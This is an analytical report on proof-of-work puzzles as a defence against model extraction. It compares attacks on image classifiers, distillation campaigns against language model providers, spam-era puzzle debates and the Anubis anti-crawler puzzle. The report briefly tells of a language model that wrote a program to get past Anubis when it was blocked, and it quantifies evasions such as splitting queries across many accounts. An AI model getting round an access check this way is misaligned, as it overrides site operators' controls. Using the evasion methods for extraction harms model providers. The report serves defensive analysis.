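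| MNIST | Knockoff Nets / CopyCat CNN | 50 | 42,513 | 98.7% / 93.2% |
| MNIST | EntropyRev | 62.2 | 58,078 | 91.0% |
| MNIST | WorstCase | 34 | 24,474 | 95.3% |
| SVHN | Reference user | 15.3 | 257 | 94.7% |
| SVHN | Knockoff Nets / CopyCat CNN | 168 | 247,506 | 92.5% / 87.6% |
| SVHN | EntropyRev | 171.4 | 224,868 | 86.3% |
| SVHN | WorstCase | 26.1 | 254 | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Reference user | 15.9 | 263 | 89.6% |
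| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff Nets / CopyCat CNN | 146 | 290,377 | 87.8% / 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | EntropyRev | 148.9 | 290,672 | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | WorstCase | 91.8 | 139,208 | 70.5% |

EntropyRev does not save the copier work. On MNIST, its total entropy was about a quarter lower than CopyCat CNN's, but its privacy cost was about a quarter higher. On the other two datasets, its privacy cost was about 2% higher. The copier's estimate predicted the provider's measure poorly, which is some evidence that privacy cost is harder to game than entropy.

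On SVHN, WorstCase took 254 seconds, slightly less than the reference user needed, while CopyCat CNN took almost three days to make a slightly less accurate copy. On MNIST, WorstCase also made a better copy than CopyCat, in 58% of the time CopyCat took. The conclusion that adapting lowers accuracy therefore holds on all three datasets when WorstCase is compared with Knockoff Nets, but only on CIFAR-10 when it is compared with CopyCat. The puzzles still made WorstCase take 333 times as long on MNIST and 646 times as long on CIFAR-10.

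The defence added only 35 seconds to the WorstCase attack on SVHN, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. The Jacobian attack on the same classifier ended with a lower privacy cost, 23.0, yet its puzzles added about 4,900 seconds. If each puzzle covered 1,000 queries, the Jacobian puzzles averaged almost 200 seconds. WorstCase's privacy cost ended further above the reference user's, so its last puzzle alone should have taken longer than 35 seconds. The privacy cost and the time may come from different runs. Someone would need to repeat the experiment to establish whether a copier can avoid the delay this way.

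Even in that run, WorstCase looked unusual on the measures it was not set up to reduce. Its total entropy was 7 times the reference user's on SVHN, 6 times on CIFAR-10 and 19 times on MNIST. A provider could calculate several measures and base the charge on whichever is furthest above normal, though this would give honest customers more ways to look unusual.

### What a copier could know about the cost

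WorstCase assumes knowledge that an outsider would rarely have. Calculating the cost exactly requires the training set, and someone who had that could train a model without querying the victim. The attack is better understood as a stress test of the defence than as a forecast of what real attackers will do.

Dziedzic and colleagues describe a more realistic copier, who estimates the privacy cost from the probabilities that the victim returns. They argue that this copier learns a picture's privacy cost only after the victim has answered, too late to decide whether to send it. That is true for a single picture, but a copier can also use past answers to predict the privacy cost of similar pictures, and the difficulty of each puzzle gives a further clue. The experiments cover a copier with a poor guide to the privacy cost and one with perfect knowledge of it, but they do not show how much a copier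 would save with a fairly good prediction.

An attacker might also send a batch of queries and abandon it if the puzzle is too hard. In the published design, the provider adds the batch's privacy cost to the user's total before issuing the puzzle, so abandoned queries still make later puzzles harder.

An attacker who generates synthetic images has no existing set to search for ones that require little proof-of-work. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that this attacker would have to generate many more candidates and discard most of them, which takes extra computation.

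They also tested WorstCase against a service that answers each query with several models and calculates the privacy cost from their votes. The attack became less effective as the number of models grew, probably because the costs of different queries moved closer together. But if the costs of unrelated and ordinary pictures also move closer together, the provider loses part of the difference on which it bases the charge.

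### Mixing ordinary and unrelated pictures

In the InOut attack, the attacker mixes occasional in-distribution pictures into a stream of unrelated ones to slow the rise in privacy cost. Dziedzic and colleagues found that InOut had a lower privacy cost than CopyCat CNN and produced a more accurate copy, but the copy was still much worse than one made by random in-distribution querying. They did not publish puzzle times for InOut.

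The calibration rule limits how much a copier can gain by mixing in-distribution pictures with unrelated ones. An average in-distribution picture adds as much to the user's total as to the expected total, so it leaves the difference between them unchanged. On MNIST with PATE, each unrelated picture adds about 0.27 to the difference. A copier who sends 10,000 pictures, one in ten of them unrelated, would end with a difference of about 270, and the last puzzle would take roughly eight seconds. If half the pictures were unrelated, the difference would be about 1,360 and the last puzzle would take more than seven hours.

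An attacker needs many suitable pictures to dilute the charge to almost nothing. An attacker who has them could use MixMatch and has little need for unrelated pictures.

### When the queries look the same

An attacker who copies a model with MixMatch faces the same charge per answer as a customer because both send the same kind of queries. Defences that refuse suspicious requests cannot tell the two apart either, so the provider must serve both or turn both away. If the provider instead imposes a charge, it can still apply the ordinary rate to every answer, and the attacker's total then depends on how many answers the attack needs.

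An attacker may need very few queries to copy a simple model. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) studies attackers who can construct any input and models that sort inputs into two classes. It treats a defence as a procedure that sometimes changes the model's label, and proves that if these changes are random, an attacker can still extract the model with only a logarithmic factor more queries.

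If an API adds new random errors each time it answers, an attacker can repeat each question and take the most common answer. The number of repetitions needed per question to get every answer right grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions.

One of the paper's examples is a halfspace, a classifier that draws a flat boundary through a space with *d* dimensions. Without noise, copying it to within an error of ε takes a number of queries proportional to

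*d* log(1/ε)

With 100 dimensions and an error of 1%, the expression comes to about 460.

The theorem does not limit the charge, because a puzzle leaves the answers intact and the provider can set the charge for each one freely. The example shows how high that charge may have to be. If 460 answers are enough and the model is worth $100 to the copier, the charge has to exceed 22 cents per answer, which is more than five hours of rented processor time. The image classifiers in the experiments are far more complicated than halfspaces and take more queries to copy. Inputs constructed to find a boundary may also look unusual, in which case a calibrated charge would be higher for the copier than for customers.

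### Splitting queries among accounts

An attacker can reduce the total puzzle time by spreading queries across several accounts, because the provider keeps a separate running total for each account, starting from zero, and puzzle time grows exponentially. With the published value of *a*, one account 1,000 units above normal gets a puzzle of about 1,760 seconds. Ten accounts each 100 units above normal get puzzles of 2.1 seconds, or 21 seconds in all.

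An attacker saves much more work over a whole attack, because an account above the line must do more work for every further batch. The next table applies the formula to the Knockoff Nets attack on MNIST, with 10,000 queries, PATE as the measure and one puzzle per 1,000 queries.

| Accounts | Queries per account | Final difference per account | Puzzle time, all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,725 | 25 years |
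| 2 | 5,000 | 1,363 | 17 hours |
| 5 | 2,000 | 545 | 5.5 minutes |
| 10 | 1,000 | 273 | 77 seconds |

The published time for one account is about six hours, far less than the formula gives. Using ten accounts would still cut that time by a factor of about 275. The undefended attack took 74 seconds, so the ten puzzles would roughly double its length. Dziedzic and colleagues considered that delay acceptable for an honest customer.

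The money saved by adding accounts depends on which of those two times is right. Six hours of rented processor time costs 24 cents, so only an attacker in a hurry might pay even a dollar for nine more accounts to avoid it. Twenty-five years costs about $9,000, so extra accounts would be cheap by comparison.

Dziedzic and colleagues reply that the defence still works against fake accounts because the copier has to solve the puzzles for each one. That is true, but each fake account gets the easy puzzles that the provider gives to new customers. When difficulty grows exponentially, ten easy puzzles take far less work than one hard puzzle. A difficulty curve that keeps puzzles easy for a customer whose total is a little above normal also keeps them easy for ten accounts that are each a little above normal.

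A gentler curve would reduce the benefit of splitting queries across accounts but not remove it. Suppose the puzzle time were proportional to the difference. An account that sends ten batches of unrelated pictures would have differences of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units, for a total of 55. Ten accounts that send one batch each would have differences of 1 unit each, for a total of 10. Splitting helps the copier because each new puzzle counts all of the account's earlier batches again.

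The paper mentions in passing that a provider could base the difficulty on the leakage from all answered queries, whoever sent them. An attacker would then gain nothing by splitting queries across accounts, but every customer would face harder puzzles whenever someone was copying the model.

### Pricing each query without a memory

Dziedzic and colleagues propose another remedy, which they did not build or test. The provider would ignore the user's history and set the work for each query by that query's leakage alone. The total work would then be the same however the copier divided the queries, so splitting them would bring no advantage. The change would also help an honest customer whose pictures are always slightly harder than normal, since the small differences would no longer build up.

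A provider that keeps no running total of each user's scores has to tell the copier's pictures from the customer's one at a time, and many of them have similar scores. A running total separates users because a small difference in the average score adds up to a large one over thousands of queries.

On MNIST, the calculation that fits the published PATE totals gives each query a score between about 0.19, when the teachers agree completely, and about 0.69. Suppose that every picture scores at one of these two extremes. The published averages then imply that about 14% of the ordinary user's pictures and 68% of the Knockoff attacker's are disputed, meaning that they score at the high end. If the provider charged only for disputed pictures, the attacker's average charge per query would be about five times the ordinary user's. No other schedule could produce a larger ratio, however steeply the charge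 rose with leakage.

On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives 76% for the ordinary user and 91% for the attacker, so the attacker's charge would be at most 1.2 times the user's. Intermediate scores could separate the two better, which a provider could check with its own traffic. But a steep schedule would also charge honest customers heavily for disputed pictures, and by this measure CIFAR-10 customers have many of them.

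### Making the copier pay in accounts

A provider could instead try to detect and close accounts used for extraction. If it closes each account after *m* suspicious queries and the copier needs *N* answers, the copier has to open about *N*/*m* accounts. If each account costs *h* to set up, including any payment, identity check or telephone number, the attack costs an additional *hN*/*m*.

SEAT, a detector proposed by Zhang and colleagues, looks for the signs such a rule would need. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) explains that SEAT uses an encoder to measure how similar queries are to one another, because the queries in an extraction attack often resemble each other in a different way from a customer's. *FDINet* (2023), which compares SEAT with a newer detector, builds the encoder from the victim model and sets the threshold so that few legitimate queries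 trigger it. A lower threshold would make *m* smaller and the attack more expensive, but the provider would close more customers' accounts by mistake.

With *m* = 1,000, the DataFree attack on CIFAR-10 would need 20,000 accounts and the MixMatch attack would need eight. MixMatch would need fewer than eight if its queries look ordinary, because nothing in them would lead the detector to close an account.

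The provider could also estimate what a group of accounts has learned together. A paper in the *Full Program* of ACSAC, a computer-security conference, introduces a monitor that does this for decision trees and neural networks. It estimates how fast individual or colluding users are learning the model, based on either the information they gain or how much of the input space their queries cover. A puzzle provider could use this estimate instead of separate account totals, which would remove most of the benefit of splitting queries among accounts.

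The provider would still have to decide which accounts belong together. If it groups them too cautiously, the copier can spread queries across several totals, but grouping them too freely may make a customer do extra work because of a stranger's queries. The copier can easily pool the answers from separate accounts, because under proof of work every account receives the victim model's true output.

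### Extraction with thousands of accounts

Reports from language model providers suggest that copiers already use very large numbers of accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of adversarial distillation. It attributed to them more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of some 670 per account.

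The average was 670 exchanges per account, but use varied widely. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also reported that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which works out at about 3,400 to 34,000 exchanges per account. Anthropic might have caught some of those accounts by counting their exchanges, but 670 exchanges is unremarkable for a business customer.

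The puzzle formula would hardly have slowed accounts of that size. On the digit classifier, 670 unrelated pictures put an account about 180 units above normal, which would trigger a puzzle that takes about four seconds to solve. For 24,000 accounts, the puzzles would take 26 hours of processor time and cost about a dollar. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has calibrated the leakage measure for written answers.

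Anthropic also describes commercial services that resell access to its models through large networks of accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction traffic with requests from unrelated customers. This resembles InOut, except that the ordinary queries come from paying customers. A provider that charged such an account for its average leakage would charge the copier too little and the other customers too much.

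The company said it identified the campaigns mostly through connections between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts showed identical patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. A prompt that could look harmless on its own looked suspicious when hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on it. A running total for each account would not have shown these connections.

Other providers have made similar accusations with fewer details. Lawfare reports that Google cited a 100,000-query attack on its Gemini models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, blamed Chinese firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for large-scale distillation.

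The effect of a charge depends heavily on the number of queries. One extra cent per exchange would have cost the copiers $1,000 in the attack Google described and $160,000 in the campaigns Anthropic described. Even the larger sum is less than 3% of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported as the training cost of one model.

The US government has since taken up the accusations. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the country's signals-intelligence, cyber-security and federal police agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI), adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three laboratories that Anthropic named. It accuses the six firms of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, through millions of requests since at least late 2024, and says the Chinese government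 probably knew.

The NSA, CISA and FBI report in their advisory that the firms spread their requests over the model makers' own interfaces, cloud companies that offer the same models, and services that combine many models behind one interface. No single seller sees the whole campaign, so each seller's running total would miss most of it unless the sellers shared their records. The agencies recommend that sellers share information.

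The agencies also report that the firms save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. A fixed monthly fee makes each further request free until the user reaches a limit, so a heavy user pays much less per answer than the average subscriber. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs of this that the agencies want providers to watch for, such as new subscriptions that quickly reach their limit and use that continues day and night. The agencies also recommend stricter identity checks, which would raise the cost of an account, *h*.

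The figures in these reports come from the accusers, and outsiders cannot easily check them. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions, which it based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3. Qian, an analyst quoted by the security professionals' association ASIS International, said that American beliefs about China's rise in AI are shaping policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

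## What legitimate users pay

The experiments found a low overhead, 1.03x to 1.23x, for a user whose images define what the provider treats as normal. Customers with other kinds of images face a higher overhead, and the calibration rule increases it the longer they use the service.

Write *c* for the privacy cost of a normal query, and suppose that a customer's queries cost more or less than that by a fraction *d*. After *n* queries, the customer's total is *dcn* away from the reference line, so the next puzzle takes

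1.0075^(*dcn*) seconds

This time doubles every 93/(*dc*) queries. A customer who is closer to normal has longer between doublings, but the doublings never stop.

### Three customers who look unusual

Dziedzic and colleagues found that the Jacobian attacker on the house-number classifier (SVHN) had a privacy cost only 11% above the reference user's, but the same number of queries took the attacker 6,424 seconds, compared with 859 for the reference user. An honest customer with the same privacy cost would have waited just as long, because the rule sets the delay from that cost alone.

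Suppose a hospital pays for a model that reads scans, but its scanner is a different make from those used to set the reference line. None of the published tests used medical scans, so this example uses the house-number figures, with a normal cost of 0.33 per query and an excess of 11% for this hospital. If the hospital sends 1,000 scans a week as one batch, the puzzle takes 1.3 seconds in the first week and 16 minutes after six months. After a year it takes ten days, which is longer than the week between batches. A hospital with the usual scanner would still be solving one-second puzzles.

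**A researcher testing robustness** wants to know how the model copes with blurred, noisy or misleading pictures. Suppose that nine in ten of the researcher's digits are distorted, and that a distorted MNIST digit counts as much towards the puzzle's difficulty as an unrelated photograph in the Knockoff attack. The puzzle for the first 1,000 pictures takes six seconds, and the one for the fifth 1,000 takes 2.6 hours. If the researcher then goes back to ordinary digits, the puzzle for every later batch still takes 2.6 hours, because ordinary pictures leave the difference unchanged.

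Suppose a customer of the CIFAR-10 classifier sends 1,000 pictures a month. The first month's pictures are normal, but the data then drifts, perhaps because the vehicles are newer than those in the training data, and the information leaked per picture rises each month by 1% of the normal amount. The puzzle takes 23 seconds after six months, half an hour after nine months, and eleven days after a year, although the latest pictures leak only 11% more than normal. Drift is worse than a constant difference because the exponent in the puzzle's solving time grows roughly with the square of the time elapsed.

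| Customer | Puzzle after 1,000 queries | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1.3 s | 3.7 s | 14 s |
| Researcher | 6 s | 2.6 hours | 2.9 years |
| Drifting data | 1 s | 8 s | 3.3 hours |

These times follow the published formula, which gives far longer delays than the published experiments once the difference is large. Capping each puzzle at 49 minutes per 1,000 queries would explain some of those experiments. With that cap, none of the three customers would wait more than about three seconds per picture, but neither would anyone copying the model.

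### Remedies and what they open up

The provider could fit several reference lines, such as one for each make of scanner, and compare each account with the nearest. On CIFAR-10, the unrelated pictures used in a Knockoff attack score 18% higher on the leakage measure than ordinary ones. If the provider added a line 10% above normal, a copier who sent 57% unrelated pictures and 43% ordinary ones would match that line on average and could keep getting one-second puzzles. On MNIST, where unrelated pictures score about twice as high as ordinary ones, this works only if no more than about 9% of the pictures are unrelated. Extra lines are therefore safest where the leakage measure already separates copiers from customers well.

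The provider also has to decide which line applies to each customer. If customers choose, an attacker will choose the most generous line. If the provider fits a line to each account's early traffic, an attacker who starts extracting the model on the first day will make extraction look normal for that account.

A single band with upper and lower bounds is easier to administer than separate lines. But the band would have to extend 11% above normal to spare the hospital harder puzzles, and every account could then leak up to 11% more than normal without getting them.

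A registered exemption is more precise. The hospital proves who it is, signs a contract, and gets easy puzzles whatever its scans look like. But a copier could buy, borrow or steal the exempt account, which is worth more the more effective the puzzles are. A quota on the account helps only if it is smaller than the number of answers a copier needs. Knockoff made a CIFAR-10 copy with 87.8% accuracy from 30,000 queries, and a hospital that sends 1,000 scans a week would send that many in seven months.

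Exemptions work poorly for robustness researchers, who would have to ask permission from the company whose model they are testing. Their traffic can also look like a Jacobian attack, whose queries are largely slightly altered copies of real pictures.

Any of these customers could instead open a new account every few months and start again at one second. That would give honest users a reason to act like a copier with many accounts, which would make the copier harder to find.

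### The dispute over spam

Researchers had the same argument about e-mail twenty years ago. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) asked how hard a puzzle would have to be to stop spam if every message needed one. They calculated from estimates of worldwide traffic that the average computer on the internet sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists, which they assumed would be exempt.

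Laurie and Clayton then used two methods to calculate how long the puzzle should take. The first was to make spam unprofitable. They put the cost of a spammer's computer at about a dollar a day and allowed another dollar for the spammer's income. They thought advertisers of high-profit goods could afford 0.1 cents per message, which spammers had once charged, although the price had since fallen to around 0.005 cents. At 0.1 cents, a spammer covers the two dollars by sending 2,000 messages a day. A puzzle that takes 43.2 seconds per message limits a machine to that number.

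The other way was to assume that spammers steal their computing power. Viruses had already infected millions of computers, and a hijacked machine could solve puzzles in the background without its owner noticing. If spammers controlled a million machines, keeping spam to at most 1% of the volume of legitimate mail would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds to solve.

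An average sender could tolerate either puzzle. But Laurie and Clayton also had one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider, and some of those customers sent far more than average.

| | Making spam unprofitable | Limiting hijacked machines |
|---|---|---|
| Spam allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43.2 s | 346 s |
| Limit for honest senders, as a multiple of the average | 8 | 4 |
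| Honest senders over the limit, by day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest senders over the limit, by hour | 5% | 13% |

The multiple for the 43-second puzzle takes into account that honest senders' machines may be four times slower than spammers'. The hourly figures are worse because spammers' machines run all day, while many honest people switch on a computer shortly before sending mail. Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring a puzzle for every message was not viable. They expected schemes that exempt trusted senders to be complex and fragile.

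Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, accepted the calculation for a uniform puzzle but argued that the amount of work could depend on the sender's reputation. They used figures from the first version of the earlier paper, which gave 75 messages a day and a 50-second puzzle. In their main design, a new sender starts at 346 seconds per message, and the time falls as the sender builds a record of clean mail. They calculated an average of about 317 seconds for a sender caught spamming and about 13 seconds for an honest one. The paper seems to set the minimum at 50 seconds, so the 13-second average is hard to explain.

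In Liu and Camp's simpler design, a new sender's computer must work for 350 seconds to send each of the first 14 messages and 10 seconds for each one after that. Whenever a filter marks a message as spam, the sender's next 14 messages take 350 seconds each again. Liu and Camp simulated this design, assuming a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly marks 1% of honest mail. Spammers averaged 349 seconds of computation per message, and honest senders averaged 52.

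Most of those 52 seconds come from the filter's mistakes. With a 1% error rate, an established honest sender has about a 13% chance that at least one of the last 14 messages was wrongly marked, which raises the average proof-of-work time from 10 seconds to about 55. The 52-second figure also seems to exclude a new sender's first 14 messages, which require more work. With them included, the first hundred messages would average about 96 seconds.

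The error rate matters even more to honest senders whose mail looks odd, because the filter misjudges them more often. The next table applies the two-charge rule to them.

| Honest messages wrongly marked | Average work per message | Messages possible in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 s | 8,640 |
| 1% | 55 s | 1,580 |
| 5% | 184 s | 469 |
| 10% | 272 s | 317 |

If the filter wrongly marks 10% of honest mail as spam, an honest sender's computing time is not far from a spammer's 349 seconds. *When Proof of Work Works* (Liu and Camp, 2006) tested many other settings, including filters that miss much of the spam, but assumed that at most 1% of honest mail is wrongly marked, in line with what filter companies claimed. It therefore showed that reputation keeps the work low for the average honest sender when the filter rarely makes this mistake, but left open what happens to unusual senders.

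Clayton still disagreed in a 2018 mailing-list thread, *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, where he repeated that work light enough for honest people to do does little to stop spammers, because spammers have more computers. The gap between their machines had also grown, as honest senders were often on smartphones while spammers used compromised servers (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2009).

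Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* took a third position, in which an ordinary spam filter would judge each message and demand work only for those that looked like spam, without keeping a record of the sender. This resembles the version of the model-extraction defence that sets the work for each query by that query's leakage alone.

Like Liu and Camp's scheme, calibrated proof of work makes the amount of work depend on what a user has done before. But new senders in Liu and Camp's scheme do the most work and earn a reduction, while new accounts on a calibrated service do the least. Past use also counts against an account permanently on a calibrated service, whereas an e-mail sender in Liu and Camp's scheme regains its standing after 14 clean messages.

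Starting each new account with hard puzzles would add only a little to the cost of splitting queries among accounts. Fourteen puzzles of 350 seconds each take 82 minutes, or about 5.5 cents of rented processor time per account. For the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported, the total would be about $1,300.

If a copier sends ordinary pictures, calibration makes no difference and the scheme becomes the uniform puzzle that Laurie and Clayton rejected. Volume also separates attackers from honest users less well here than it did for spam. At 2004 sending rates, a hijacked machine would have sent about 47,000 messages a day, while an honest machine sent 60. The MixMatch copier needs 8,000 answers in total, fewer than many honest customers would use.

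### Puzzles on the web

Since 2025, many websites have made visitors' browsers solve hash puzzles to keep out crawlers that collect text for AI companies. The best-known program, Anubis, withholds a page until the browser finds a hash that begins with a set number of hexadecimal zeros, four by default. Finding a hash with four zeros takes 65,536 tries on average. The browser then gets a token that lets it in for a week.

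According to Scrappey, which sells scraping tools, the code-hosting site Codeberg said in August 2025 that Anubis had blocked most scraping for several months, but that many AI crawlers had since begun solving its puzzles.

This drop in traffic doesn't show that the required computation deterred anyone, because Anubis also requires visitors to run JavaScript, which simple crawlers cannot do. A commenter on *Sometimes CPU cores are odd*, a 2025 post on the Anubis project's blog, considers the JavaScript requirement the useful part, since running a full browser is a nuisance for crawler operators while the puzzle takes a server only about 10 milliseconds. Codeberg's experience fits this explanation, since learning to solve the puzzles would not have let crawlers back in if the computation had kept them out.

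In August 2025, Ormandy estimated in *Anubis* that a crawler could earn a week's access to every site using the project in about six minutes. He used the project's 11,508 GitHub stars as a stand-in for the number of sites, and assumed the speed he had measured on a free Google cloud machine, about two million hashes per second.

His estimate assumes that the crawler keeps its tokens. A crawler that discarded them and solved a new puzzle for every page would need about nine hours on the same machine for a million pages, which would cost 35 cents at Amazon's price of four cents an hour.

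Raising the difficulty enough to deter crawlers would also shut out readers. In a forum thread that includes a comment by hedora, one participant suggests that two cents of work per page would cost crawlers $2 billion over 100 billion pages. Another, jsnell, replies that two cents means about two hours on a server's processor or ten on a phone, and that real visitors might tolerate a ten-thousandth of that. At Amazon's ordinary price, two cents buys only half an hour of processor time, but that is still far more than jsnell thinks visitors might tolerate.

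Visitors are also at a disadvantage because browsers compute hashes slowly. *PoW Buster*, the documentation for a fast puzzle solver, gives about 100,000 hashes per second for Anubis in Chromium on a powerful desktop. The solver reached 89 million per second on one thread of the same type of processor. Its developer opposes the use of these puzzles on the open web. Solving times also vary among ordinary devices. A similar puzzle called Cap.js took 4.6 seconds on a cheap Samsung phone and 0.3 seconds on a recent MacBook.

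Some sites set harder puzzles. A forum user, semiquaver, complained that a site with mailing lists for the video software FFmpeg required six zeros, which took about 180 seconds on an iPhone 17. Six zeros take 16.8 million tries on average, which would put the phone at about 93,000 hashes per second, close to the Chromium figure.

Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, calls Anubis's proof-of-work puzzle a "regressive tax". When Anubis blocked a language model he had asked to read a Linux kernel discussion, the model wrote a program to get through. He estimates that the default puzzle takes about 1.3 milliseconds in such a program and 130 in a browser, where a person waits one to five seconds in total, including the page load and reload. Crawlers can also share a token, while each human visitor has to solve the puzzle to get one. Zakaria adds that the puzzle shuts out text-only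 browsers, feed readers and screen readers because they don't run scripts, although a screen reader used with an ordinary browser would not have this problem.

The maintainers accept much of this. They describe Anubis as "a bit of a nuclear response" and warn that it may block useful crawlers such as the Internet Archive's. Site owners can exempt such crawlers by adding them to a list. In the 2025 blog post, the maintainers wrote that "implementing the proof of work challenge may have been a mistake". They have also announced a puzzle that needs a lot of memory, which should reduce the advantage of fast solvers.

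Unlike website visitors, customers of a model API connect through their own programs, so they can use the same fast solver as a copier and don't need a browser that runs scripts. Each batch also requires a new puzzle, so a copier cannot reuse one solution for a week. The web's experience is therefore weak evidence against requiring a calibrated amount of work from unusual accounts. It is much better evidence about the minimum work required of everyone, which website operators could not raise enough to hinder crawlers without driving away people on phones.

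### Delay, batteries and electricity

The reference user's overhead was low partly because, judging by the published times, one puzzle covered about 1,000 pictures. A one-second delay per batch matters little to an overnight job that sorts a day's photographs, but someone waiting for the result of a single picture bears the whole delay for that one picture.

The provider could let customers solve a puzzle in advance that covers their next 1,000 queries, so interactive users would rarely notice a delay. But the provider would have to set the difficulty before seeing those queries. Only the next puzzle's difficulty could reflect them, and a copier could abandon each account before solving it.

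Puzzles can make automated programs time out. Suppose a customer's software abandons a request after a minute, and the customer is 500 units from the line, where the formula sets an average solving time of 42 seconds before rounding. At that average, about one puzzle in four would take longer than a minute. If the software resends the batch and the provider counts it as new queries, an unusual customer moves even further from the line.

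Battery drain is small at low difficulty. Zakaria assumes 20 joules per puzzle for the screen and processor, and a phone battery holds roughly 50,000 joules, so a hundred default Anubis puzzles would use about 4% of a charge. A single three-minute puzzle at five watts would use nearly 2%. For model APIs, battery drain matters mainly when an app on the phone contacts the provider directly. Otherwise the app's developer solves the puzzles on a server and pays for the computation.

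Small delays and energy use add up over many users. Zakaria calculates that if people worldwide solved ten million Anubis puzzles a day, each year they would spend about 230 person-years waiting and use about 20 megawatt-hours of electricity. The number of puzzles is a guess, and he acknowledges that crawlers and AI tools use far more energy.

Dziedzic and colleagues discuss energy in their ethics statement. They argue that ordinary users do very little extra computation, and that an attacker's puzzles use less energy than training the substitute model, which is often done on graphics processors. The claim about attackers conflicts with the purpose of the defence, because if the puzzles are a minor part of an attack's energy use, they can hardly make it much more expensive.

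The claim about ordinary users is sound as long as one puzzle covers many queries. At 100 watts, one second of work per 1,000 queries uses 28 kilowatt-hours over a billion queries. A separate one-second puzzle for every query would use 28 megawatt-hours.

The ethics statement leaves out the provider's own computation. The puzzles added 26 seconds of work for the reference user's 24,000 pictures of house numbers. In separate timings of the service, calculating the privacy cost of those pictures added about 720 seconds, nearly 28 times as much. The provider has to do this calculation for every customer, even ordinary ones.

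## Prices, caps and charges for refused requests on language models

Dziedzic and colleagues designed calibrated proof of work for image classifiers with only a few classes. A language model writes its answer token by token, often choosing each one from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more. A provider could treat every token as a classification and have teacher models vote on it, but the teachers would be expensive to run and their votes hard to interpret.

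Each teacher would have to be a language model trained on a separate part of the data. Fifty teachers of the victim's size, each trained on a fiftieth of the text, would together need about as much training computation as the victim did. All fifty would then have to process every answer before the provider could set a puzzle.

The voting formula also works poorly with a large vocabulary because it adds a term for every rival token. With 250 teachers, the noise setting from the MNIST experiments and 100,000 rival tokens with no votes, the formula's bound on the probability *q* exceeds 1 unless the leading token gets more than about 60 votes. A leading token with fewer votes gets the maximum privacy cost. An answer of 2,000 such tokens would have a privacy cost of about 50, compared with at most 0.69 for one picture.

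Counting the teachers' votes would probably measure the wrong thing, even if the count were accurate and took little computation. Teachers disagree most where many wordings are equally good, as in a short story, and less where the next token is nearly forced, as in much computer code. A novelist could therefore get harder puzzles than someone collecting programming answers to copy the model. Privacy cost also measures how much an answer depends on any single training record, whereas a skill such as debugging comes from many records. Using entropy instead would add almost no computation, since the model already calculates each token's probability, but it would also give the novelist harder puzzles.

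A more direct measure comes from *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, which asks how much a model's logits reveal about the query beyond what the correct label already reveals. Write *X* for the query, *Z* for the logits and *Y* for the correct label. The measure is the conditional mutual information

*I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) − *H*(*Z* | *X*, *Y*)

where *H* is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about *Z* once the quantities after the bar are known. If the result is zero, the logits tell a copier nothing about the query that the correct label didn't. The paper uses the measure to train a transformation of the model's outputs, not to set prices. It would need a lot of adapting for that purpose, because it averages over many queries, requires a known correct answer, and applies to logits, whereas the copiers Anthropic described collected written answers. Nobody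 seems to have published a measure of leakage in free text that a provider could use to charge each user.

### A puzzle beside the token bill

The examples for image classifiers set *p*, the provider's own price per query, to zero. But language model providers charge for tokens, and that charge is far larger than the cost of solving any puzzle a customer would tolerate.

The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 would have cost $640,000, or four cents each, if each produced 2,000 output tokens at $20 per million. The token count and the price are both round assumptions, and the estimate leaves out input tokens. A ten-second puzzle on every exchange would take about 44,000 core-hours. At four cents per core-hour, the puzzles would cost just under $1,800 and add 0.3% to the bill.

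Each puzzle would have to take a core-hour to double the bill. On a machine that tries a million hashes per second, that means a puzzle of about 32 zero bits. The fast solver written for Anubis puzzles tries 89 million per second on one thread and would solve the same puzzle in about 40 seconds, so the provider would have to add another six bits or so to bring the time back up to a core-hour. Customers whose software still ran at a million hashes per second would then wait days for each puzzle.

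The comparison depends on how the copier gets access. The subscription price in the next table is based on the assumption that a heavily shared subscription costs a tenth of the token price.

| Access | Price per million output tokens | Bill for 16 million exchanges | Puzzle that doubles the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive model, full price | $20 | $640,000 | 1 hour |
| Cheaper model, full price | $5 | $160,000 | 15 minutes |
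| Shared subscription | $2 | $64,000 | 6 minutes |
| Free tier or stolen account | $0 | $0 | Any puzzle |

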